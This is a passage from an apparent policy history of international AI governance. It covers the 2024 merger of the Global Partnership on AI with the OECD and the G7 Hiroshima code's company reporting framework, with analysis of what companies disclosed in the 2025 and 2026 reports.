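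The writers also depend on what AI companies publish, as the 2018 panel would have. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on the 2026 edition. They could correct mistakes, but a summary of existing research cannot include tests that a company has not disclosed.

The report gained a potential rival in August 2025 when, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the UN General Assembly adopted terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues responded by narrowing the report's scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition leaves those broader topics to the UN panel and others and concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. Bengio and colleagues also used new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe how AI might develop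 by 2030.

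## 2024: the Global Partnership merges with the OECD's AI work

### Why the members chose a merger

The working group on the Global Partnership's future met five times between January and May 2024, according to GPAI's concept note. In March it presented the Executive Council with a choice between leaving the OECD and merging with it. In a merger, the Global Partnership would keep its name.

The Executive Council chose the merger on 7 March, the day it received the options. A secretariat outside the OECD would have needed a new host, and the members had just spent a year without agreeing on terms with their existing one. The merger also addressed some of the duplication that the United States had complained about in 2020. The OECD was running separate secretariats for its own AI work and the Global Partnership, as Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge* (2024) reported, and each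 had its own experts.

Some members still had doubts. When the Executive Council approved the plan on 4 June, it asked for a clearer explanation of what the support centres would do. One member then wanted firmer wording on equal treatment and control of the budget. Macron and Trudeau discussed the partnership privately at that month's G7 summit in Italy. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment, after which silence would count as approval.

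Ministers announced in New Delhi on 3 July that the partnership would merge with the OECD's AI work. In the same declaration, published by GPAI (2024), they recalled their promise of the previous December to strengthen the partnership's "unique and independent identity".

### What the merger combined

The merged body includes every OECD country and every member of the original Global Partnership. Its experts come from the partnership's expert group and the OECD's network. One secretariat at the OECD replaced the previous two.

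Until the merger in July 2024, the name "Global Partnership on AI" referred to a separate body that OECD staff served. Since then it has referred to the OECD's AI programme with some extra countries in it. Members evidently found this confusing, because ministers confirmed the name in the Belgrade declaration of December 2024 "to remove any ongoing uncertainty" (GPAI, 2024).

The merger also undid a decision from 2020, when the United States insisted that the partnership should not make policy. The merged body discusses AI policy and can approve guidance and frameworks. It also works with the OECD committee of officials responsible for AI governance, which Brookings says gives it a direct channel into the OECD's policy recommendations.

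### Who sets the work plan and who pays

The *Council* is a meeting of ministers, expected to take place once a year according to the concept note. It gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions. The country in the chair pays for the meeting.

The *Plenary* has most of the formal power. It meets twice a year and approves the work plan, budget, publications and new members. It decides by consensus, so any government can block a decision. The three support centres, the heads of the expert working groups, and representatives of business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community can speak but not vote.

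A *Steering Group* of interested governments and these other participants meets about once a month to prepare the Plenary's decisions, but it cannot make decisions itself. Its government members for the rest of 2024 were to be the EU and 15 countries, of which only India and Serbia were outside the OECD.

OECD staff draft the work plan, and the Plenary approves it. At the Belgrade meeting, an OECD official told ministers that the secretariat was developing the 2025 plan and outlined the proposed projects, according to the summary record (GPAI, 2025). Governments, experts and the centres can now suggest projects through the Steering Group, whereas under the old rules the experts' working groups proposed each project.

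OECD staff also do most of the drafting of reports, which go through these steps:

1. The secretariat writes an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group and then the Plenary comment on the outline.
3. The secretariat writes the full report in consultation with experts.
4. The Plenary approves the report and releases it under the logos of both the Global Partnership and the OECD.

Most of the partnership's money comes from the OECD's core budget, to which all OECD countries contribute. Members outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year, whereas the contribution to the old secretariat was €54,000. If all 29 old members had paid that sum, the secretariat would have received about €1.6 million a year, far less than Brookings thinks a new international body needs. The eight members now outside the OECD owe a total of €160,000 a year. The low fee makes the partnership cheap to join but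 leaves it dependent on the OECD's budget. The Plenary approves the partnership's share of that budget, and OECD governments adopt the whole budget.

### What non-OECD members gained

Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore gained a say in work that had belonged to OECD members. The concept note promises them an "equal footing" in every discussion and decision. The Plenary decides by consensus, so India can block a report as easily as the United States can. The OECD was also arranging to let their citizens apply for secretariat jobs.

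The choice of chairs suggests that the promise was acted on. Each pair combined a country outside the OECD with a member country: India and Slovakia in late 2024, Serbia and Slovakia in 2025, and Singapore and South Korea when ministers met in February 2026.

This equality has limits, because the OECD's own Council adopts any change to the AI Principles, and countries outside the OECD have no vote there. These countries' share of the membership also fell, from six of 28 countries in 2023 to six of 44 after the merger, even though the reform was meant partly to bring in more of the developing world.

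### What independent experts lost and kept

Experts lost much of their control over what the partnership publishes. Under the old rules, they were solely responsible for what they wrote. Now OECD staff write the reports, and governments must approve them before they can carry the partnership's name. A member could block a report because one of its findings is embarrassing. But the experts' main problem under the old rules was being ignored, and governments will find it harder to ignore a report they have approved.

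The concept note also restricts entry to the expert group. Some experts used to nominate themselves, but they now need a nomination from a member government or an invitation from the secretariat. They can then stay indefinitely. The heads of the working groups sit in the Steering Group and the Plenary, so experts can at least argue their case to officials directly.

Experts can also run projects outside the official work plan, under an "affiliated brand" with its own logo. They must tell the members, who then have three weeks to comment, and find funding elsewhere. This preserves some of the experts' old freedom, but the logo shows readers that governments have not approved the result.

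The centres in Montréal, Paris and Tokyo kept more of their independence because their own governments still pay for them. OECD officials told Science|Business that those governments would also still decide what the centres do. Each centre has a seat on the Steering Group and can propose and lead practical projects. Other members can name a national AI institute to join the expert community. But the concept note contains no plan for a fourth centre, so Canada, France and Japan keep an advantage over the other members.

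### Who belongs now, and whether Morocco joined

The merged partnership began with 44 countries, made up of the 38 OECD members and six others, and the EU also took part (OECD, 2024). On 13 February 2026, the Maltese government announced that members had accepted its application (Ministry for the Economy, *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, 2026). Saudi Arabia's entry became public eight days later (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance*, 2026). The total is now 46 countries plus the EU.

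That is 18 more countries than in 2023. Sixteen of them joined automatically because they belonged to the OECD, and the other two, Malta and Saudi Arabia, joined by applying.

Applicants now need the agreement of every existing member, up from two-thirds under the old partnership. They must also adhere to the OECD AI Principles and meet the other entry conditions. OECD officials would not comment to Science|Business on whether China might join. The unanimity rule makes China's entry even less likely, since the United States alone could block it.

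Morocco, Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Romania and Rwanda expressed interest in joining the partnership at an informal ministerial meeting during the Paris summit in February 2025, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025). *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites "Morocco's decision to join" as evidence that the partnership was becoming more representative. That description is wrong, or at least premature. Its source is The North Africa Post's *Morocco to join Global Partnership on AI* (2025), but under that headline the newspaper also reported only that the seven countries had "expressed their interest".

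Malta is the only one of the seven on the OECD's list of members. Malta and Romania had already adhered to the AI Principles by December 2023. The other five had not, and would have to do so before they could qualify.

### Belgrade, and the summit planned for Bratislava

The first Plenary took place on 12 and 13 November 2024. Ministers met in Belgrade on 4 December and agreed on a declaration that commits the partnership to study many subjects, including jobs, data protection, intellectual property, farming, biotechnology, the environment, and "risk identification and mitigation". The ministers did not mention dangerous capabilities in frontier models, which government testing bodies had met in San Francisco to work on the month before.

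Members struggled to agree even on this broad text. Someone suggested citing UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which ministers had reaffirmed in New Delhi five months earlier, but the enlarged membership could not agree to do so. The EU also needed more time for its internal procedures, according to Tanjug's *Begovic* (2024). EU governments completed their approval on 19 December, as the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) records.

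The next ministerial Council was due in Bratislava. Slovakia told other EU governments in May 2025 that it would host a Global Partnership summit there on 25 and 26 November, where ministers would adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" (Council of the EU, *Global Partnership on AI Summit*, 2025). Slovakia did hold a forum on AI that week. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, lists the forum's main events as a high-level AI summit, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists no Bratislava declaration, and its latest entry is the one from Belgrade.

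Ministers next met as a Council in February 2026, alongside the New Delhi AI summit, and the two chairs issued a summary instead of a declaration. The partnership's ministers do not seem to have jointly adopted a text since 2024.

### Agentic AI, the policy toolkit and other work

The work has continued more quietly. In the February 2026 summary published by the OECD, ministers welcomed plans to track more governments' AI policies and publish live data on computing capacity and investment. They also wanted more companies to use the Hiroshima reporting framework. At least one project survived the merger. SAFE, the old expert group's generative AI project, was on Slovakia's draft programme for Bratislava.

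The plan also includes further analysis of agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A company that lets such a system send emails or change software has to decide which actions need a person's approval. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* examines how organisations handle this, using their answers to version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire. These answers give the partnership evidence from companies that the old expert group had no regular way to collect.

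The most substantial new product is the AI Policy Toolkit, a website for governments first released in June 2026. An official who wants to expand the use of AI in farming, for example, can search it for policies that other countries have tried. The search engine uses AI to match the meaning of a question rather than its exact words. The toolkit covers six policy areas and "does not evaluate, score, or rank countries", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*. This probably makes it easier for governments to use the toolkit openly, but it also means the toolkit won't show which policies are failing.

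OECD staff developed the toolkit through interviews and four workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa (OECD, 2026). In its launch article, the OECD set a target that outsiders can check, something the old partnership rarely did. Within a year, there should be concrete cases in which the toolkit helped a country turn principles into policy.

### Did the merger rescue the partnership or absorb it?

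Brookings argued in September 2024 that the merger would rescue the partnership by giving it the suitable structure, stable budget and clear mission it had lacked. Audrey Plonk, a senior OECD official, told Science|Business that the merger gave the work "an institutional home". The Brookings argument was mostly a forecast, because the merged body had not yet held its first Plenary. Some of it has since come true. The partnership no longer has to renegotiate its hosting agreement, its staff are working to an approved plan, and two more countries have joined.

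The forecast about inclusion has been less accurate. Plonk said that Africa was a focus for new members, but Senegal is still the only African country in the partnership. In July 2026, 29 countries, ten of them African, signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brazil and Serbia, which belong to the partnership but not to the OECD, also signed, so they are now in a rival body as well.

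Science|Business described the merger at the time as turning the partnership into "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which non-members could influence decisions. The old website stopped publishing updates immediately after the announcement. The history of the toolkit also supports Science|Business's description. The OECD's *Scoping Note for an AI Policy Toolkit* (2025) went to the OECD's ministerial meeting in June 2025, and according to the launch article, that meeting started the work. The Global Partnership's ministers welcomed the project eight months later. The OECD then released it as the "OECD AI Policy Toolkit", "under" the Global Partnership.

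On this evidence, the OECD did absorb the partnership, keeping mainly its membership, centres and name. The independent body of experts that Canada and France wanted in 2018 did not survive, but the rules of 2020 and 2022 had already weakened it. India and the other members outside the OECD have the best reason to call the merger a success, because they now have a vote on the OECD's AI work.

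## 2024–2026: how companies report on the Hiroshima code, and what the reports show

### How the OECD built the questionnaire

When the G7 published the Hiroshima code in October 2023, it had no way to find out which developers followed it. On 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 committed in the Trento Declaration to developing one. Its working group on digital policy then asked the OECD for ways to monitor how organisations applied the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

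The OECD designed a questionnaire that companies fill in about themselves, which is milder than the usual kind of monitoring, where one party checks on another. A task force of 17 organisations helped design it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the French testing laboratory LNE and the non-profit SaferAI. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists all 17 ("HAIP" is short for Hiroshima AI Process). Involving companies was sensible because they know which questions they can answer, but it also gave them some influence over how searching the questions would be.

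Twenty organisations in ten countries took part in a pilot between 19 July and 6 September 2024, and the OECD published a report on it on 23 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, and the first reports were due by 15 April. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that promised to take part. According to the list of reports on the OECD website, 12 of them had submitted reports by the end of April, and Amazon submitted its report in October.

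That is a good record for a voluntary scheme, but the task force did worse. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues found in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026) that fewer than half of the task force's 17 members had submitted a report by late 2025. Meta, which helped to shape the questions, is not on the OECD's list for 2025 or 2026.

### Version 1: 39 questions in seven parts

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains the whole of version 1. Each of its seven parts covers one or more of the code's 11 actions:

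| Part | Actions covered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding and evaluating risks | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 |
| 2. Managing risks and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 |
| 3. Public reporting on AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 |
| 4. Internal governance and incidents | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 |
| 5. Labelling AI-made content | 7, 10 | 2 |
| 6. Research on safety and social risks | 1, 7, 8 | 4 |
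| 7. Using AI for the common good | 9 | 4 |

Only one of the 39 questions, on whether a company uses incident reports to help identify risks, has a yes-or-no box. Companies answer the rest in their own words, with no limit on length. Some questions contain several others, so companies have more than 39 to answer. One in part 1 covers risk metrics, channels for reporting flaws and rewards for people who report them. Another, on security, has five numbered sub-questions.

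According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months. Before publishing the answers in full, OECD staff check only that the organisation comes from an eligible place, that no question is blank and that the links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD's website lists participating organisations under a "HAIP Brand", which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

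The OECD can delist an organisation that gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report. This is the strongest sanction in the scheme, but OECD staff do not look for such cases, so they would have to learn of a false answer from someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee. An outsider could catch a company that falsely claimed to publish safety evaluations, but would find it much harder to catch a false claim about who can access the company's model weights.

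### Companies that could not take part

Under version 1, an organisation had to be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership, or a place that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. China meets none of these conditions, so the rules excluded Chinese developers.

They also excluded companies in some countries that had declared support for the Hiroshima process. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 such countries in the Friends Group: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam. Three of these belong to the EU, and Bogen and colleagues were unsure whether the EU's adherence to the Principles might cover them. Thailand, one of the other ten, helps to lead the Friends Group's workshops on reporting, but a Thai company could not submit a report under version 1.

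Bogen and colleagues want the OECD to admit organisations from every Friends Group country, and point to significant AI development in Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Governments could also make their countries' organisations eligible by adhering to the AI Principles, which a country can do by writing a letter. The OECD kept the location requirement when it piloted version 2.0, and every 2026 report so far comes from an organisation in a country that already qualified.

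### How two companies answered on finding risks

Under action 1 of the code, developers should test their systems for dangers such as hacking, models that copy themselves and help with biological weapons.

The OECD turned most of the procedure in action 1 into questions. In part 1, companies explain how they classify risks and look for them throughout a system's life, how they test whether a model is ready to leave development, and whether they use independent experts. In part 2, they explain whether they test in secure environments and what they do with the results.

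However, the OECD left out most of the list of dangers. Bias, discrimination and privacy come up in parts 2 and 3, but no question mentions biological weapons, models that hack or models that copy themselves. A company could therefore answer all 39 questions without revealing whether it had tested for any of the three. The OECD also asked companies how they define "unreasonable risks", a phrase the G7 left undefined in the code, so each company supplies its own definition.

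In the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) from Anthropic, a developer of frontier models, more than 30 of the 39 answers only direct the reader to the company's Transparency Hub, a section of its website. These include seven of the eight answers in part 1; the eighth is "yes". The answer on classifying risks, for example, is a single sentence naming the relevant section of the Hub. The exceptions are mostly about governance. In those answers, Anthropic wrote that all staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, when they join, and that it had signed an agreement with other developers to share information about threats.

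Anthropic had good reason to link to its Hub, because it had already published a good deal about its testing, and copying that into the report would not have helped readers willing to follow a link. But the company can change the Hub at any time, so someone who opens the April 2025 report a year later cannot tell from it what Anthropic was saying about its testing at the time.

The Japanese telecoms company KDDI (2025) wrote that it classifies risks separately for each use of AI, based on its corporate group's published principles and on Japanese and international guidance. This method suits a company that mostly uses AI for particular purposes. A chatbot that explains phone bills poses different risks from software that helps run a mobile network, even if both use the same model. A developer of general-purpose models can't rely on this method alone, because it doesn't know in advance how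 customers will use its models.

KDDI's report is also typical of its kind of company. Bogen and colleagues found that telecoms operators and IT service firms tended to fit AI into their existing risk management, with ethics committees, security rules and legal review. Their reports were thorough but dealt very little with the risks of frontier models. Comparing KDDI's report with Anthropic's therefore shows that the two companies see their jobs differently, but gives little evidence of which does its job better.

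### What three studies could find out

Three groups examined the first round of reports. The OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?* in September 2025. Ema and colleagues, three academics at Japanese universities, interviewed people who had written reports. Bogen and colleagues, who worked for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, published in January 2026.

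| Study | Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 20 company reports | Which practices companies say they have | Whether they follow them |
| Ema and colleagues | Interviews with 11 of the first 19 reporters; a meeting in Tokyo | Why large companies took part and what confused them | What small companies think; why others stayed away |
| Bogen and colleagues | 24 company reports, 110 survey replies and some interviews | How the reports differ, and what some readers want from them | How widely people in AI know or use the framework |

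None of the researchers inspected a company's records or tested a model, so the studies cannot establish whether reporting made any AI system safer.

The OECD's position is also awkward, because it runs the framework and wants more companies to join. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, its own summary of the findings, concludes that investment in AI safety is "growing" and that the exercise signals "a cultural shift". A first round of reports cannot show growth, since there is nothing earlier to compare it with. Nor can 20 volunteers show that the culture of an industry has changed. (Some later OECD pages give the number of reports analysed as 25, but five of those arrived after the study came out.)

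Ema and colleagues interviewed seven Japanese and four American companies in April and May 2025, for 30 to 45 minutes each. They asked to speak to the people who had written the reports, and promised them anonymity. At a few companies they could speak only to someone at the Japanese branch, and sometimes several companies shared a session, where participants may have been less frank. The eight organisations they failed to interview included Anthropic and all five small and medium-sized reporters, going by the table of company sizes in the appendix to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues. The complaints that the questionnaire was hard therefore came from companies that could afford compliance staff, and smaller ones probably found it harder.

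Bogen and colleagues tried to reach people who had not taken part. They recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so their sample was whoever happened to see the survey and reply. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. People in professional AI groups are more likely than others to have heard of it, so awareness among all companies that use AI is probably lower.

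The Brookings study discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, give money to Brookings, and that one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. Its criticisms are still sharper than the OECD's, and anyone can check them against the companies' public reports.

### What the companies disclosed and what they left out

According to the OECD, companies that develop highly capable models described capability thresholds in their reports, meaning levels of ability at which they add further safeguards. Many companies use red-teaming, and some use AI tools to help test their models. Companies that sell to the public tend to publish documents about each model, while those that sell to other businesses mostly put the information in contracts, where outsiders can't see it. Most companies told users when they were dealing with AI, but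 only some of the larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar technical labels, the subject of action 7 of the code. Companies worked with governments and universities more than with civil society groups.

Companies may have had reasons other than the Hiroshima code for doing what they reported. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noticed how often companies mentioned EU legislation as an influence on their approach. (The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies elsewhere to adopt EU rules.) A company that tests its models because it expects European regulators to ask would report conduct consistent with the code, even if the code had no influence on it.

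The reports' main weakness is that they are hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that they ranged from 9 pages (Data Privacy and AI, a German firm) to 60 (Microsoft). Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, meaning organisations that use their own or other people's AI. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. TELUS Digital, a Canadian service firm, submitted 43 pages even though it marked several parts as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

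The reports' vagueness is a bigger problem than their length. Companies described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates or test scores, that would show how well the measures worked. Most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out. If a company says it has a process for reviewing high-risk systems, for example, readers can't tell from that alone whether the process has ever been used or has blocked a product.

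Bogen and colleagues blame the OECD's questions for part of this. Many were about whether a company did something, and a company could answer truthfully by saying that it had a policy. Companies tended to confirm that they had policies on privacy without describing how they remove personal details from training data. On accountability, they revealed little about who is responsible for what.

More surprisingly, they found that some developers of large models gave less detail than smaller firms did, even though these developers face the most public attention and have the most staff to write reports. Some wrote at length about institutions and procedures but stayed vague about how these work in practice, and others mostly supplied links. Bogen and colleagues suspect that such companies prefer to control what they disclose by using their own documents. A kinder explanation is that the companies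 had already published the details elsewhere and saw no point in repeating them. Both could be true, and either way, readers who want to compare companies have to gather the information from several websites.

### Why companies take part, and why they object to ranking

Filling in the questionnaire takes time and exposes a company to criticism, and no law requires it. Ema and colleagues found that companies had five audiences in mind. Some wanted recognition from the G7 and the OECD. Others hoped to show national regulators that they were responsible, and perhaps to influence future rules. Companies that sell to businesses wanted to answer customers' questions about risk before signing contracts. Some wrote for the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs.

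The fifth audience was the company's own staff. To answer the questions, whoever writes the report has to find out what the lawyers, engineers and security team are each doing, and in some companies evidently no one had done this before. Several interviewees from Japan said coordinating the departments was one of the hardest parts. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) has a worksheet that staff can pass between departments.

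This internal benefit is the most plausible way reporting could make AI safer, because having to write about their practices can help organisations notice gaps and close them. However, the evidence for it comes from participants' own accounts, and they may have wanted to justify the work time they had just spent on the exercise. Bogen and colleagues asked organisations in their survey whether completing the questionnaire had encouraged changes to their internal policies. That would have been a better test, but their published findings don't include a count of the answers.

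At a meeting at the University of Tokyo on 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed reporters and officials a set of criteria for evaluating reports, with a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. The argument against ranking is that it could punish honesty, because a simple scoring system may favour a company that writes smoothly about its commitment to monitoring over one that admits a gap in its monitoring. Companies would then write their reports to score well. Ema and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it, and add that a fair evaluation has to allow for differences between industries and cultures. They would rather give companies credit simply for submitting a report.

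The objection is not surprising, since the people who raised it worked for companies that would be ranked. Their argument still has some merit, because the OECD does not check the answers, so a ranking would mostly measure how well companies write.

But Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with strong practices gets no reputational benefit from reporting if outsiders can't tell its report from a weak one. They also note that companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. The disagreement is about what the framework is for at this stage. A ranking would scare off some companies, which is a problem if the aim is to get them used to reporting, but readers must be able to identify the careless ones if the aim is to put pressure on them.

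Bogen and colleagues propose several measures short of a ranking. Companies would say which parts of a report an outsider had audited, who did the audit and what they found. Readers could filter reports by company size and type. Governments and large customers could take good reports into account when awarding contracts or funding, which would give companies a commercial reason to write them well.

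### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, beside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. Organisations from seven countries had tested it. According to the OECD (2026), the main change is that the questions now depend on what an organisation does. The OECD distinguishes three roles:

- *Model developers*, which train AI models.
- *Application developers*, which build products on top of models.
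- *Deployers*, which use AI in their own work or services.

A bank that uses another company's chatbot can therefore focus on how it uses the chatbot, without having to explain how it protects model weights it doesn't have. Under version 1, companies were unsure which role to write from, and firms far from model development marked whole parts as irrelevant. Version 2.0 addresses this criticism better than it addresses the others.

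The OECD simplified the form and gave it more structure to help small firms. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now have boxes to tick as well as space for an explanation, so a small company without a policy team can tick the practices it has and add a few sentences. The OECD also added questions on AI agents and linked the form to its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, so that a company can name a tool it uses instead of describing it.

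The boxes also partly address the complaint that reports were hard to compare. Readers can now count how many companies report a given practice, whereas the OECD could only write "many" or "most" when it analysed the first round. But ticking a box is easy, and a company that has run one outside test can presumably tick the same box as a company that commissions them every month. To tell the two apart, readers still need the written explanations, which were the weak part of the first round.

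Some criticisms remain. The OECD still doesn't "review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies submit, according to its page of reports. Visitors can search that page by keyword, country and period, but not by company size or role, the filters Bogen and colleagues had wanted. They had also suggested a separate "lite" form for organisations with few resources, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations of everyone else. The OECD decided to simplify the main form instead.

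Version 2.0 may also save work for companies that sell in Europe, because they could reuse a fair amount of evidence. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared it with the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models. According to a post published by the OECD, 80 percent of the questions concern matters that EU rules also cover. Of those, 58 percent, or a little under half of all the questions, have "strong or partial" alignment with the rules. The post also says that the main thing a Hiroshima report adds is public access to the report.

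### Who reported in 2026

The OECD announced at the launch that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new form. It published 31 reports on 2 October and four more by 19 November. Of the roughly 55 organisations on the OECD's list of pledges, only about 20 had a 2026 report by then. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank had pledged but not yet reported, along with most of the small French firms on the list. At least 14 organisations not on the list also reported, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi.

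Some of the missing reports may still arrive, as the OECD has moved the deadline for inclusion in its next analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027. So far, the pledges have been a poor guide to which companies would report, whereas in 2025 nearly every company that promised a report delivered one on time.

The OECD list also shows where the reporters come from:

| Country | 2025 reports | 2026 reports, to 19 November |
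|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Others | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

France accounts for the entire increase. No French organisation reported in 2025, and ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. This suggests that companies report when their own government or industry promotes the scheme. That is encouraging because it means recruiting works, but the French numbers may be hard to sustain once another country holds the presidency. No organisation from the United Kingdom or Italy reported in either year, although both are G7 members and Italy held the presidency when the OECD designed the framework.

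Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 reported again in 2026. The nine that have not include SoftBank, the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks and the Israeli model developer AI21. Most of the nine submitted their only report by May 2025, so they have missed the OECD's 12-month deadline for an update.

The types of organisation that report have also changed. The newcomers include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelance workers. The OECD (2026) wanted this change, and says the revisions extend the framework "beyond large model developers". Transport operators and marketplaces make decisions about AI that affect many people, so it's useful to know how they make them. But the G7 wrote the Hiroshima code for developers of the most advanced systems, and a growing number of reports is no longer good evidence that more of those developers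 are taking part. Cohere, a Canadian company, is the clearest example of a developer of large models that reported in 2026 but not in 2025.

### First findings from the 2026 reports

The OECD will publish its full analysis after the January deadline. Its staff have so far written two short articles about the 31 reports published in October, and the second, on AI agents, has the more detailed figures. An agent can mistakenly delete a file or make a wrong payment before anyone has checked its work.

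According to that article, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Of those 26, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they include agents in their risk management throughout a system's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system in which an agent works, including the tools it can use, the data it can access and the other software it connects to (OECD).

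The last figure matters most because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once somebody connects it to a company's email and customer records. Testing the model alone will miss many of the risks. Even the smallest firms can recognise this. One of the eight, a company with fewer than ten employees, looks at each tool's connections and "what it could do without human action".

These numbers still count only what organisations wrote. The 18 that did not describe an assessment of the whole system may have carried one out without reporting it, and some of the 20 with specific practices may have only a paragraph in a policy document. But the counts are more useful than anything the first round produced, because they identify a specific practice that most reporting organisations did not mention. The OECD can ask about that practice more directly in the next round, and customers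 can already ask their suppliers about it.

It will be difficult to tell whether the 16 returning organisations have improved since 2025, because the questions and format have changed. The seven themes stayed the same, so a researcher could still compare the written answers with some work. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a stable core of questions to allow such comparisons, with separate parts that the OECD could update as the technology changed.

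### Which safeguards address which risks?

In October 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a more basic criticism in the paper *Unmitigated?* They describe the Hiroshima framework as an initial attempt to standardise reporting that remains "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They argue that reporting frameworks should ask each company which AI risks it faces and which measures address them. The criticism applies to both version 1 and version 2.0, which had come out four months earlier.

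For example, two companies could both truthfully report that they red-team their models, even if one spent three months testing whether its model could help somebody make a dangerous virus and the other spent an afternoon trying to make its shopping assistant swear. A reader who saw only a list of practices couldn't tell them apart. If each company had to list its risks and the measures it takes against each one, the reader could see what the testing was for and whether any serious risk had not been addressed.

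Saeri and colleagues found evidence that companies tend not to volunteer this information. They collected 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and checked whether they acknowledged any of 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model did the first sorting, and people reviewed every result. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent did not acknowledge any AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 percent did not, plus or minus about eight points.

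The companies that acknowledged risks mostly named familiar ones, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Almost none mentioned dangerous capabilities or companies racing each other at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 experts had rated these among the most severe risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 percent misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

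The study suggests what happens when companies choose which risks to discuss, as the OECD let them do in version 1. The questions in that version left out weapons, hacking and self-copying models, although the G7 had named all three in the code. The study does not measure the Hiroshima reports directly, however. Its sample excluded several developers of the most capable models because they were not on the stock market, and a company can manage a risk without writing about it.

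Saeri and colleagues compare AI reporting with climate reporting, which also began with voluntary disclosures that nobody could compare, then gained a common format and later legal duties. They cite research which found that when the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. This suggests that disclosure can change behaviour, but it is weaker support for the Hiroshima framework as it stands, because the British duty was compulsory. Emissions can also be measured in tonnes, while there is no equivalent unit for the risk that a model helps to make a weapon.

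A standard list of risks would have drawbacks. Lawyers may advise a company not to admit in public that its product could help cause a disaster, and some companies would respond with the same cautious paragraph every year. The list could also put off small firms, which Bogen and colleagues warn may be discouraged by requests for too much detail. But the OECD now sorts organisations by role, so it could ask about weapons, hacking and self-copying only of those that train models, which are the organisations the G7 had in mind when it wrote the list.

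## 2025–2026: the G7 moves from AI adoption to the security of frontier models

### Canada's summit in June 2025

Canada held the G7 presidency when the Hiroshima reporting framework opened in February 2025, but the statement on "AI for Prosperity" that leaders issued at their June summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, was mostly about increasing the use of AI in government and small firms. According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, officials would create a G7 AI Network, plan how to expand successful government projects, and build a catalogue of open-source tools for members to share.

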